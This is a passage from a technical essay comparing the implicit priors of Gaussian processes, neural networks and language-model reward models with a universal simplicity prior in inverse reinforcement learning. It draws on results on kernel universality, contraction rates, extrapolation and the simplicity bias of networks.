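Micchelli and colleagues prove that the RBF kernel is universal, whatever its width. A linear kernel is not universal, because sums of linear functions are linear. They also show that a kernel on the surface of a sphere, which is a series of increasingly wiggly components, is universal exactly when every component has a positive coefficient. The size of the coefficients doesn't matter, so a kernel whose coefficients fall by a factor of a billion from each component to the next is still universal.

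According to van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, the support of a GP prior consists of the functions that its kernel sums can approximate. The RBF kernel is universal, so these are all the continuous functions on the region. The support of GPIRL's prior therefore includes the coloured-object reward, which no prior over linear functions includes. Although this reward jumps suddenly, a grid has finitely many states, and some continuous function passes through any finite set of rewards as long as the states have different features.

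If two states have the same features, a GP gives them the same reward with probability 1, whatever the kernel. Suppose the features in objectworld left out the distance to outer colour 2. Two cells equally far from colour 1 could then have true rewards of +1 and −1, and every function of the remaining features would be wrong by at least 1 on one of them. GPIRL would have to attribute the resulting behaviour to mistakes by the demonstrator. A universal prior over programs that read a complete description of the state could give the two cells different rewards. A kernel's universality also covers only a bounded region, so two functions can agree closely inside it and differ by any amount outside.

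### How little weight a reachable reward can have

A prior can put extremely little probability near a reward function that is in its support. Suppose a person's reward jumps from −1 to +1 at some threshold, such as a speed limit. The next table gives the prior probability that the reward at one state exceeds the reward at another by at least 2, under the RBF kernel and under the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|), which produces much rougher functions. Both kernels have variance 1. The table also expresses each probability in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability.

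| Distance between the states | Probability, RBF | Cost, RBF (bits) | Probability, exponential | Cost, exponential (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 6.4 | 3.8% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 16 | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 51 | 0.13% | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 295 | 0.0002% | 19 |

Both kernels are universal, but at a distance of 0.1 their penalties differ by a factor of 16. Each further halving of the distance roughly quadruples the RBF penalty and doubles the exponential one.

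The same quantity for a whole function determines how fast a GP learns. Van Zanten and van der Vaart (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, show that the speed at which the posterior closes in on a true function f₀ depends on two things, which the 2011 paper combines into one formula:

φ(ε) = min ‖h‖² − ln P(|f(x)| < ε for all x)

Up to constants, φ(ε) equals −ln P(f is within ε of f₀ everywhere). The second term is the negative log probability of a ball of radius ε around the zero function. The first is the amount added by moving that ball to f₀. In this term, h ranges over functions within ε of f₀, and ‖h‖ is the kernel's norm. If h is a weighted sum of kernel functions centered at n points, with values u at those points, then ‖h‖² is uᵀK⁻¹u, the quantity GPIRL penalizes.

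For the RBF kernel in d dimensions, the cost of the ball around zero grows no faster than (ln 1/ε)^(1+d), which is very slow. The cost of moving the ball depends on the smoothness of f₀. If f₀ is very smooth, like the functions that the RBF prior itself produces, the error falls almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is now the number of observations. If f₀ has only a finite number β of derivatives, the bound on this cost grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, and the bound on the error falls only as

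(1/ln n)^(β/2 − d/4).

For a function of one feature with two derivatives, this bound, taken at face value, implies that a learner with 100 observations would need about 110,000 to halve its error. A Matérn kernel, which has an adjustable smoothness, would need about 570 if its smoothness matched the function's. Van der Vaart and van Zanten also prove that the RBF prior can do no better than a logarithmic rate on a broad class of functions of limited smoothness. For these functions, the posterior probability of a neighbourhood of the true function goes to zero when the neighbourhood's radius shrinks as some power of 1/ln n. They call the prior's performance on such functions "disastrous", unless the data adjust its length scale.

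These results assume noisy but direct measurements of the function. There is little reason to expect faster learning from demonstrations and comparisons, because the prior weight does not depend on the data and they usually carry less information about a reward than a direct measurement. Rewards with thresholds are also not unusual. The reward in the highway task has two, one in speed and one in distance from the police.

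Letting the length scale vary helps a great deal. Van der Vaart and van Zanten describe a prior that stretches or compresses the inputs by a random factor and achieves the best possible rate for every β. In the table, raising the relevance weight from 1 to 100 makes a distance of 0.1 count as 1, which cuts the RBF figure from 295 bits to 6.4. GPIRL can make this change because it learns its relevance weights. However, it uses a different hyperparameter prior and keeps only a single best guess, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The change also means that each observation informs the learner over only a tenth of its previous range, even where the reward hardly varies.

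The number of features matters even when the prior assumes the right smoothness. For functions of d features with β derivatives, the best error rate any method can guarantee from n observations is n^(−β/(2β + d)). For β = 2, halving the error then takes 8 times as much data with 2 features and about 16,000 times as much with 24. GPIRL handled 24 distances in objectworld because its relevance weights could suppress the 22 that didn't matter. An objective that depended on all 24 would be much harder to learn.

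### The cost compared with program length

Under a universal prior, the learner's total excess loss is at most the length of the shortest program for the true reward function. A GP gives every single function probability zero, so the same argument has to use a neighbourhood. Suppose the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with true reward R₀. After n comparisons, the expected excess loss of a learner with a GP prior is at most

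−ln P(R is within ε of R₀ everywhere) + nε²/2,

measured in nats, which are units of 1.44 bits. The first term takes the place of the program length. The second is the price of using functions that are only close to R₀: an error below ε in each reward changes a reward difference by less than 2ε, and this costs at most (2ε)²/8 per comparison. To keep the second term constant as n grows, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which raises the first term. A universal prior has no such second term for a computable R₀, and its bound stays the same for any number of comparisons.

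For very smooth rewards, the GP's bound rises only like a power of ln n, so the practical difference may be small, but it is large for a threshold. A program that returns +1 below some value t and −1 above it is short, and specifying t twice as precisely takes about one more bit. The RBF penalty for a change of the same size roughly quadruples when the change must happen within half the distance.

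A program can compute a GP's predictions to any desired accuracy, so a universal mixture over computable predictors includes those predictions among its hypotheses, although the mixture itself can't be run in practice or in principle. The mixture's total loss can exceed the GP's by at most the length of that program, but there is no fixed limit on how much the GP's loss can exceed the mixture's.

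*Information Consistency of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (2008) bounds the GP's cumulative loss directly and finds that the result depends strongly on the kernel. Van der Vaart and van Zanten object that this analysis requires the true function to have a finite kernel norm, but a draw from the prior has a finite norm with probability zero. For the RBF kernel, all functions with finite norm are analytic, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. A bound that holds only for functions with finite norm overstates how well the method would do on most objectives.

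### Predictions away from the data

The kernel also determines what the learner expects where it has no data. In the earlier RBF example, if the reward at feature value 0 is known to be 1, the posterior mean at distance x is exp(−x²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−x²). The linear kernel 1 + x·x′ instead describes straight lines with random height and slope. The last two columns show the means after the learner also finds out that the reward at feature value 1 is 1.5.

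| Feature value | RBF, mean / variance | Linear, mean / variance | RBF, mean after second reward | Linear, mean after second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 1 / 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 / 1.00 | 1 / 9 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1 / 100 | 0.00 | 6 |

One known reward gives no evidence of a slope, so the linear kernel's mean stays flat and only its variance grows. A second reward determines the line, and the mean then rises without limit, with a variance of zero. In both cases, the RBF kernel's mean returns to the prior mean away from the known states. A robot that maximizes the posterior mean goes to the end of its range under the linear kernel, but stays close to the better of the two known states under the RBF kernel. How neural networks extrapolate depends on their architecture.

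The RBF kernel makes the robot cautious only if the known rewards are positive. Had the reward at 0 been −1, the mean would be −0.61 at distance 1 and −0.01 at distance 3, and the robot would prefer the states it knows least about. An engineer who sets the prior mean to zero is therefore assuming something about how good unfamiliar states are. Comparisons do little to correct this assumption, because they cannot determine the zero point of the rewards. In the example from Chu and Ghahramani's method, where a person picks A over B, the estimates are +0.36 for A and −0.36 for B. An option unlike either gets 0, so it ranks above B even though nobody has judged it.

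At distance 3, the variance is back at its prior value, which is a warning that the prediction is uncertain. But the variance does not show whether the kernel is wrong, because in GP regression with a fixed kernel it depends only on where the observations are, not on the values observed. At a distance of 0.1 from the known reward of 1, the RBF kernel predicts 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the person's threshold lies between the two points and the true reward is −1, the prediction is wrong by about 20 standard deviations.

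### Kernels for abrupt changes

A short length scale allows a sudden change anywhere, but rewards with thresholds are usually flat except in a few places. Levine and colleagues therefore designed a warped kernel, which they used whenever GPIRL received continuous features. It passes each feature value x through a sigmoid,

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)),

and applies the RBF kernel to the result. The centre m marks the place where the reward may change quickly, and the scale ℓ controls how narrow that place is.

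Suppose that m is 3, ℓ is 0.1 and the relevance weight is 25. Under the warped kernel, the rewards at feature values 2.9 and 3.1 have a correlation of only 0.07, while those at 0 and 2 have a correlation of almost exactly 1. A plain RBF kernel with the same weight gives a correlation of 0.61 for the first pair and practically 0 for the second. The warped kernel does not force the reward to be sigmoid-shaped, since the reward can still vary freely near m.

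The algorithm has to learn m and ℓ along with everything else it learns. Levine and colleagues explain that it can get stuck because the gradient with respect to m falls to zero as ℓ becomes small, so a misplaced threshold stays where it is. Each feature also has only one centre, so modelling a driver who cares about two different speed limits would require a kernel with two centres for speed.

Warping also changes how the model extrapolates. Far above the threshold, w(x) is nearly 1 for every x, so the kernel treats all those values as the same state, apart from a small noise term. The predicted reward therefore stays at the level of the last data beyond the threshold instead of returning to the prior mean, and its variance stays small. If a robot has only seen distances up to 10, the learner will be almost as confident about the reward at 1,000 as at 10.

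In one version of their method, Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, put the GP on f(s) = r(s) + γV\*(s), the reward of a state plus the discounted value of what follows, rather than on the reward itself. They then recover the reward by subtraction. Suppose a corridor has four states, only the last has a reward of 1, the task ends there, and γ is 0.9. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, but the values of f are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An RBF kernel, which favors smooth functions, fits the values of f far more easily than the rewards. However, the prior now describes the environment as well as the person, because blocking the corridor would change f without changing what the person wants.

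### Learning the features

Warping treats each feature separately, so it can't help when the reward depends on a pattern across many features. In binary world, a benchmark from work on neural-network IRL, every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The learner receives the nine colours as features.

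Similarity between features is almost useless for predicting reward here. Turning one cell blue can change the reward from +1 to −1, yet an RBF kernel with all relevance weights at 1 gives the two patterns a correlation of 0.61. Two patterns with four blue cells each and none in common have the same reward but a correlation of only 0.02. Adjusting the relevance weights doesn't solve this, because all nine cells matter equally. If every weight is very large, the learner must learn the reward of each of the 512 patterns separately. Adding the number of blue cells as a feature would reduce those patterns to ten values.

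The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) searches for such features using two layers of GPs. The first layer maps the given features to hidden features, and the second maps the hidden features to a reward. The reward is linked to the demonstrations by the same maximum-entropy observation model as in GPIRL. Since the exact posterior is intractable, training maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the demonstrations.

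In binary world, the deep GP and GPIRL both performed satisfactorily on the training grid, but the deep GP did significantly better on new grids. When Jin and colleagues plotted the states by their hidden features, states with the same reward formed clusters, though they had been thoroughly mixed in the original features. The deep GP also outperformed GPIRL in objectworld, on both old and new grids, and its lead grew with more demonstrations. In the highway task, it produced the policy closest to the optimum and the lowest probability of speeding near the police. The other methods compared were linear, and the experimenters had written all the true rewards. The results therefore show that the model can discover a useful combination of features, but not how often human objectives have that form.

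The added flexibility makes the prior harder to interpret. In a single-layer GP with zero mean, the predicted reward far from the data is zero. In a deep GP whose two layers both have zero mean, the hidden features return to zero instead, and the predicted reward is whatever the second layer has learned for hidden features of zero, which could be the highest reward in the model. The variance does not guard against this, because Jin and colleagues found the full Bayesian prediction too computationally demanding and used point estimates of the hidden variables in their implementation.

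### More reward functions or more flexible ones

Other Bayesian nonparametric models let the number of reward functions grow. They address a different problem, in which demonstrations may come from several people who want different things. Choi and Kim applied a Dirichlet process to this problem in 2012. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) builds on their approach and spreads the computation over several processors.

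The sampler goes through the demonstrations one at a time. It assigns each to an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times the demonstration's probability under that group's reward. It starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α times the demonstration's probability under a newly drawn reward. If the other 19 demonstrations form groups of 10 and 9 and α is 5, the prior probabilities are 42% for the first group, 38% for the second and 21% for a new one. The sampler then adjusts each group's reward and goes through the demonstrations again.

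Katupilla and Lakshminath tested this on a 10 × 10 objectworld with two simulated experts, one who sought red objects and avoided blue ones and one with the opposite preferences. After 500 rounds, the sampler had grouped all 20 demonstrations correctly but had not recovered the right rewards. With both scaled to unit length, the true and recovered weights were an average distance of 1.355 apart. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.08, which means they were almost unrelated. A single maximum-entropy reward for all the demonstrations came slightly closer, at 1.194.

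With three experts, the sampler's sorting was only moderately accurate. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute this to the experts' overlapping behaviour. The default grid happened to contain no blue objects, so an expert who loved blue and avoided red could only show that it avoided red. Dividing the work among eight processors made the computation 4.8 times faster but largely destroyed the grouping, because the merging step counted slightly different copies of one reward as separate rewards.

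Each of these rewards is still a weighted sum of 16 given features. A Dirichlet process can supply any number of these rewards, but none of them, nor any average of them, including the posterior mean, can represent the coloured-object reward. If one person had the coloured-object reward, the sampler might split that person's demonstrations into a group that approaches colour 1 and a group that avoids it. This could explain each demonstration fairly well, but there would be no single reward function to apply to a new state. Giving every group a GP reward would make the individual functions more flexible, but each group would need enough demonstrations to learn its reward.

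An Indian-buffet prior, which Choi and Kim brought to IRL in 2013, does enlarge the class of individual functions. It is a prior over which features exist, with no upper limit on their number, and Choi and Kim used it to build new features from logical combinations of the given ones. With the extra feature "near both", the coloured-object reward becomes a weighted sum:

R = −1 · (near colour 1) + 2 · (near both)

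The reward is +1 near both colours, −1 near colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. Nobody has to know beforehand that this combination matters, but the prior has to spread its weight over many other combinations. With 24 yes-or-no features, there are more than 16 million ways to choose which ones must all be true.

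## What network architecture and training favour

Neural networks find useful combinations of features by computing them in hidden layers and adjusting them during training, so nobody has to put a prior over a list of candidate combinations. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned to networks because GPIRL needs more inducing points as rewards grow more complicated, and soon requires too much computation.

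In binary world, a GP may need an inducing point for nearly every one of the 512 colour patterns, and the same rule on a 5 × 5 neighbourhood would have 33 million patterns. A network needs only four hidden units. Write c for the number of blue cells and (z)₊ for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

R = (c − 3)₊ − 3(c − 4)₊ + 3(c − 5)₊ − (c − 6)₊

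is +1 for four blue cells, −1 for five and 0 for any other number. Each unit only has to add up the colours, so a larger neighbourhood needs no more units.

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the maximum-entropy observation model and replaced the GP with a network that maps a state's features to its reward. At each step, the algorithm computes the reward of every state, solves the decision process and adjusts the weights θ along the gradient

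Σₛ (μ_D(s) − μ_R(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrations visit state s and μ_R(s) is how often the policy for the current rewards would visit it. If the demonstrations visit a cell 0.8 times per path and the current policy 0.3 times, the gradient pushes that cell's reward up with a strength of 0.5. The change in the weights also alters the rewards of other cells that activate the same hidden units. The cost of evaluating a reward no longer depends on the number of demonstrations, but the algorithm still has to plan at every step.

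The training objective includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Because every setting of the weights produces a reward function, it is also a prior over reward functions, but its formula does not show which ones it favours.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared GPIRL with a network that had two hidden layers of ReLUs, using simulated demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more as the number of irrelevant colours grew. In binary world, the network clearly outperformed GPIRL, which recovered the right reward for some patterns it had encountered but gave new patterns rewards that were inaccurate and too smooth overall. A five-layer network also learned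 both tasks from the raw map, without precomputed distances or neighbourhoods, though it needed still more demonstrations. That version doesn't require anyone to choose features, but its designers chose convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter everywhere on the map and so assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs.

### From a language model to a reward model

Reward models for language models learn from comparisons and need no planning. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, describe the usual construction. Developers start with a pretrained language model that they have fine-tuned on examples of good responses. For a prompt x and a response y, it computes a final hidden vector e(x, y), which its last layer normally turns into scores for the next word. Developers replace that layer with a linear "head"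 that has a single output:

r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

They then train the head and the rest of the network together to minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that a person preferred, y⁻ is the other one and σ is the logistic function. This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model.

Training produces one set of weights and no posterior, so a score of 2 looks the same whether the answer is of a familiar kind or unlike anything in the training data. The fit is also imperfect. When Lochab and Zhang compared a reward model's scores with the preference data behind it, they had to discard about 25% of the pairs because the model scored the rejected response higher. These disagreements may include mistakes by both people and the model.

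The scale of the rewards depends partly on the training procedure. If a reward function ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards always lowers the loss. For example, the loss on a pair falls from 0.127 to 0.018 when the reward difference doubles from 2 to 4. Without weight decay, the rewards would therefore grow without limit if training never stopped. Contradictory comparisons usually prevent this, since a pair ranked wrongly by 4 has a loss of 4.02, but a large network can memorize many contradictions. The scale matters later because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the KL-penalized optimum as halving the penalty β.

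The training procedure also influences which reward function is learned. With fixed features, a linear head trained on comparisons is a linear classifier whose inputs are the differences e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, leads such a classifier to the maximum-margin solution if some solution classifies all the data correctly. Among the directions w that rank every pair correctly, training therefore approaches the one that makes the smallest reward gap within any pair as large as possible, although the loss function contains no such preference.

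### A linear head as a Gaussian process

Suppose that developers freeze the features e and train only the head. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s². The rewards of any finite set of responses are then weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their mean is 0, and the covariance between two rewards is

E[(w · e(x, y)) (w · e(x′, y′))] = s² e(x, y) · e(x′, y′).

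The prior over rewards is a GP whose kernel is s² times the inner product of the features. Minimising the total loss plus weight decay λ‖w‖² finds the peak of this GP's posterior, with s² = 1/(2λ).

This GP is much more restrictive than one with an RBF kernel, because its support contains only functions that are linear in e. If e has d components, the feature vectors of any d + 1 responses are linearly dependent, so their rewards satisfy a fixed linear equation with probability 1. The equation that excluded the coloured-object reward is an example. If the true reward violates such an equation, no number of comparisons can correct the GP's error. The restriction is less severe for a large language model, because d is in the thousands and the features are much richer than distances to coloured objects.

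The identity also helps explain what a single set of weights leaves out. Suppose one feature is active only in answers that contain computer code, and the training comparisons contain no code. The gradient for that feature's weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it to zero. The GP posterior keeps the full prior variance s² for that weight. If the feature has the value 5 in a new answer, it adds 25s² to the variance of that answer's reward. A trained head gives the same answer a definite score, part of which may come from its random initialization.

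Reward models are rarely trained with frozen features, and Lochab and Zhang treat the weights that produce e as trainable. When these weights are trained, the kernel changes, and the network's prior is no longer this GP.

### Infinitely wide networks

A network with random weights becomes a GP again if its layers are very wide. Mingard and colleagues trace this result to Radford Neal's work in the 1990s, which later researchers, among them Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, extended to deep networks. For one hidden layer with H units, the output is

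f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x),

where the vⱼ are independent output weights with mean 0 and variance s², and hⱼ(x) is the output of hidden unit j. If the hidden units also have independent random weights, f(x) is a sum of H independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, f becomes a GP as H grows, with the kernel s² · E[h(x)h(x′)]. With finite H and fixed hidden units, this is the linear-head GP. Widening the layer replaces a kernel that depends on a particular random draw with an average over all draws. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives the kernel of a deep network.

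For ReLUs with Gaussian weights and no constant terms, the average has a closed form. The correlation between the outputs for two inputs depends only on the angle φ between them:

(sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / π

In binary world, this kernel has the same problem as the RBF kernel. With blue coded as 1 and red as 0, turning a fifth cell blue in a pattern with four blue cells lowers the reward from +1 to −1, but the correlation between the two patterns is 0.90. Two patterns that each have four blue cells but share none of them have equal rewards and a correlation of only 0.32.

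The GP limit describes networks before training, or networks that a Bayesian samples from the posterior. The neural tangent kernel describes training by gradient descent. If training moves the weights only slightly from their initial values θ₀, the network is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at θ₀. This is a linear head again, now with the features g(x) and the kernel g(x) · g(x′). As the width goes to infinity under the standard scaling, the weights move so little that g stays fixed, and training becomes a kernel method.

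The approximation fails when training changes the features substantially. Mingard and colleagues point out that infinitely wide networks in this limit cannot learn features, whereas finite ones can, which allows them to transfer features between tasks. They do not think feature learning is the basic reason networks generalize, since the kernel limits often perform about as well on standard image datasets. Binary world may be an exception. Wulfmeier and colleagues' finite network learned it well, but it should be hard to learn with a fixed kernel that places states with opposite rewards close together. They did not test the infinite-width limit, so feature learning is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for their network's success.

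### Extrapolation in straight lines

A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so its reward eventually rises or falls at a constant rate, or stays flat, along any straight line of inputs. A GP with an RBF kernel returns to its prior mean instead.

Suppose that a learner in binary world knows the exact rewards of neighbourhoods with up to five red cells but has never seen one with more. In terms of the number of red cells m, two ReLUs fit all its data:

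R = −(m − 3)₊ + 3(m − 4)₊

The table compares this network with a GP that has m as its only feature, an RBF kernel and a prior mean of zero.

| Red cells | True reward | ReLU network | GP, posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (known) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 (known) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.0 |

Both learners overestimate the first unknown neighbourhood, because the reward was rising where the data ended. A system that maximizes the GP's mean would choose six red cells, just outside the known range. One that maximizes the network's reward would choose nine, as far from the data as possible, where the network predicts nine times the highest reward that exists. Other networks would fit the same data, including the one with four units, which is right everywhere, so which network is learned depends on the initialization and the training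 procedure.

If a driver values every extra bit of speed equally, the network's straight-line extrapolation stays correct while the GP's prediction goes to zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues' network also predicted unseen patterns in binary world much better than GPIRL did. But that comparison tested interpolation, because the new grids came from the same random process as the training grid and nearly all of their patterns had familiar numbers of blue and red cells.

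Under the kernel above, the prior standard deviation of an infinitely wide ReLU network grows in proportion to the length of the input. With a full posterior, its predictions far from the origin are therefore very uncertain unless the data determine them. A single trained network still extrapolates linearly there but gives no measure of this uncertainty.

Reward models for text are harder to describe in these terms, because the space of possible answers has no straight lines. Most language models also normalize the final hidden vector, which limits its length, so the score cannot exceed that limit times the length of w. However, this ceiling can be far above any score that the training responses received.

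### A bias towards simple functions

How a network extrapolates depends on which of the functions that fit the data it learns. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured which functions a network favours in a setting small enough to count them. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function appeared. The relative frequency of a function f estimates P(f), its weight in the network's implicit prior.

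If the network had no bias, each function would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the same function would almost never appear twice. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function followed the formula 1/(88.7 · r), so the most common function had a probability of about 1%. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated from the formula, because 10¹⁰ samples can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude.

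All the frequent functions were simple. As a computable substitute for program length, they used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how many new patterns appear as one reads through the string. The results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃ is the approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The bound applies when the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and sends many weight settings to the same function. It shows that any bias in such a map must favour simple functions, but not that a given map is biased. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. In a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs, probability again fell as complexity rose, this time with complexity measured by how many images lay close to a decision boundary.

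The researchers could not vary the networks' bias towards simple functions in this experiment, so it left open whether that bias is why networks predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 paper. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. Increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakens the bias and makes these networks chaotic, meaning that small changes in the input lead to unrelated outputs.

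In 1,000 runs for each target function, both kinds of network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and then predicted the function's outputs for the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with large initial weights made many more errors than the other kind. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. In a similar test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 runs of each network, the less biased network produced no functions with a complexity below about 70, and the more biased one produced none above about 70.

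The less biased network still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions with complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as those with complexity 20. The network with small initial weights and a ReLU network both came close to exact cancellation.

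Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs supported the same conclusion, since larger initial weights made predictions worse there too. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probabilities in those cases, so they argue from the similarity of the patterns. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) offers empirical support for the view that learning is a form of compression.

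These experiments tested yes-or-no functions and classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, not reward models, which output real numbers and often fail to fit a sizeable share of their training comparisons. Mingard and colleagues developed their method for discrete functions, and their 2023 version named continuous functions as an important subject for further research. It also cites findings of a similar bias in transformers, the architecture of most language models, but again only for Boolean functions. Reward models probably share some form of the bias, but its strength has not been measured, nor has which reward functions count as simple when the inputs are texts.

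### Initialization, architecture and gradient descent

A prior from random weights would matter little if training itself strongly favoured some functions over others. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They did this a million times from different random weights, each time recording the network's labels for 100 test images. Then they drew a million samples, without gradient descent, from the posterior of the corresponding infinitely wide network.

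About 10³⁰ labellings of the test images were possible, but the same few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and posterior sampling. Both methods found 913 of the same labellings, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Results were similar for clothing images, film reviews and several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture's prior is the main source of the bias and that SGD makes smaller adjustments.

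Others give SGD a larger role. The maximum-margin result shows that SGD can select a particular solution even when the model is linear. Studies reviewed in the 2023 paper found accuracy differences of up to 5% between training with small and large batches, though the number of training steps may explain part of this. No general theorem shows that SGD samples from a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), it would do so if the random noise in the gradients were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training, but ordinary training guarantees neither condition.

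Two methods can have nearly the same accuracy and still favour different functions. The neural tangent kernel's average error on the digits was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but it missed labellings that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspect that its infinitely small training steps are the cause.

The 97.70% figure is also less reassuring for a reward model than it looks, because the comparison treats two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary test images, whatever they do elsewhere. That definition is sensible for predicting more images of the same kind, but an optimizer searches for unusual inputs with high scores. On those inputs, second-order differences between training runs could be large without affecting these figures.

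The spread of the random initial weights hardly affects a ReLU network's bias toward simple functions, but it can remove the bias in a tanh network. Mingard and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite depth and very large weights, the tanh network's prior becomes uniform over all functions. They call such settings artificial, and engineers avoid them, but the result shows that a large network doesn't necessarily prefer simple functions. Only the head of a language-model reward model starts from random weights, so the prior measured in these experiments is at most the prior of the network before pretraining.

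### Upper bounds and minimum weights

The similarity to a universal prior is easy to see. Both include very complicated functions but give exponentially more weight to simple ones. The mathematical guarantees are different, though. For the universal prior P_U, a theorem by Leonid Levin, which Mingard and colleagues quote, gives limits on both sides:

2^(−K(f)) ≤ P_U(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c depends only on the choice of universal computer. The bound for networks limits the probability only from above. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function with complexity 100 could have a probability of 2^(−100), but 2^(−10,000) would satisfy the bound equally well.

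The proof that a universal learner loses at most K(R) bits uses only a lower bound on the weight of the true reward function, so an upper bound does not help. The proof also applies to a mixture of all hypotheses, whereas a reward model is a single function. Sterkenburg's doubt that simplicity makes a learner reliable therefore applies directly to these networks.

Networks hardly ever produce some simple functions. Mingard and colleagues examined a function of five yes-or-no inputs whose 32 answers are the pattern 1001 repeated eight times. In their ordering of the inputs, the answer is yes exactly when the last two inputs are equal, a rule that takes one line of code. The function did not appear once in 10⁸ random networks, so its probability is almost certainly below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a code length of at least 24 bits. A uniform prior gives every function of five inputs a code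 length of 32 bits, so the network's prior shortens the code for this rule by at most 8 bits.

People can easily have objectives of this form. Someone might want formal answers to formal questions and informal answers to informal ones, whatever the other features are. A network might still learn the function from enough data even though it is rare in random networks, and the binary-world reward is a more complicated rule of a similar kind. But on parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd, a trained network's predictions can be worse than chance, although the program for parity is also very short.

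Mingard and colleagues reply to such examples with statistical arguments, which show that a function drawn from the network's prior usually has a probability close to the upper bound, so all the simple but rare functions together have little weight. This applies to functions that the network generates. A person's reward function does not come from random network weights, so it could be one of the exceptions. A universal prior has no such exceptions because it gives substantial weight to every simple function.

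The gap between a network's prior and a universal prior can grow with the number of features. In the experiment with seven inputs, the fitted formula assigns the least probable function about 134 bits, slightly more than the 128 bits needed to list all its answers. With 30 yes-or-no features, such a list has over a billion entries, but under a universal prior a function would still need only as many bits as its program, plus a constant. No published bound guarantees anything similar for a network, and none could do so for every computable function, because random weights and a fixed architecture define a computable prior. Mingard and colleagues accept this limit and describe the resemblance to Solomonoff's prior as qualitative.

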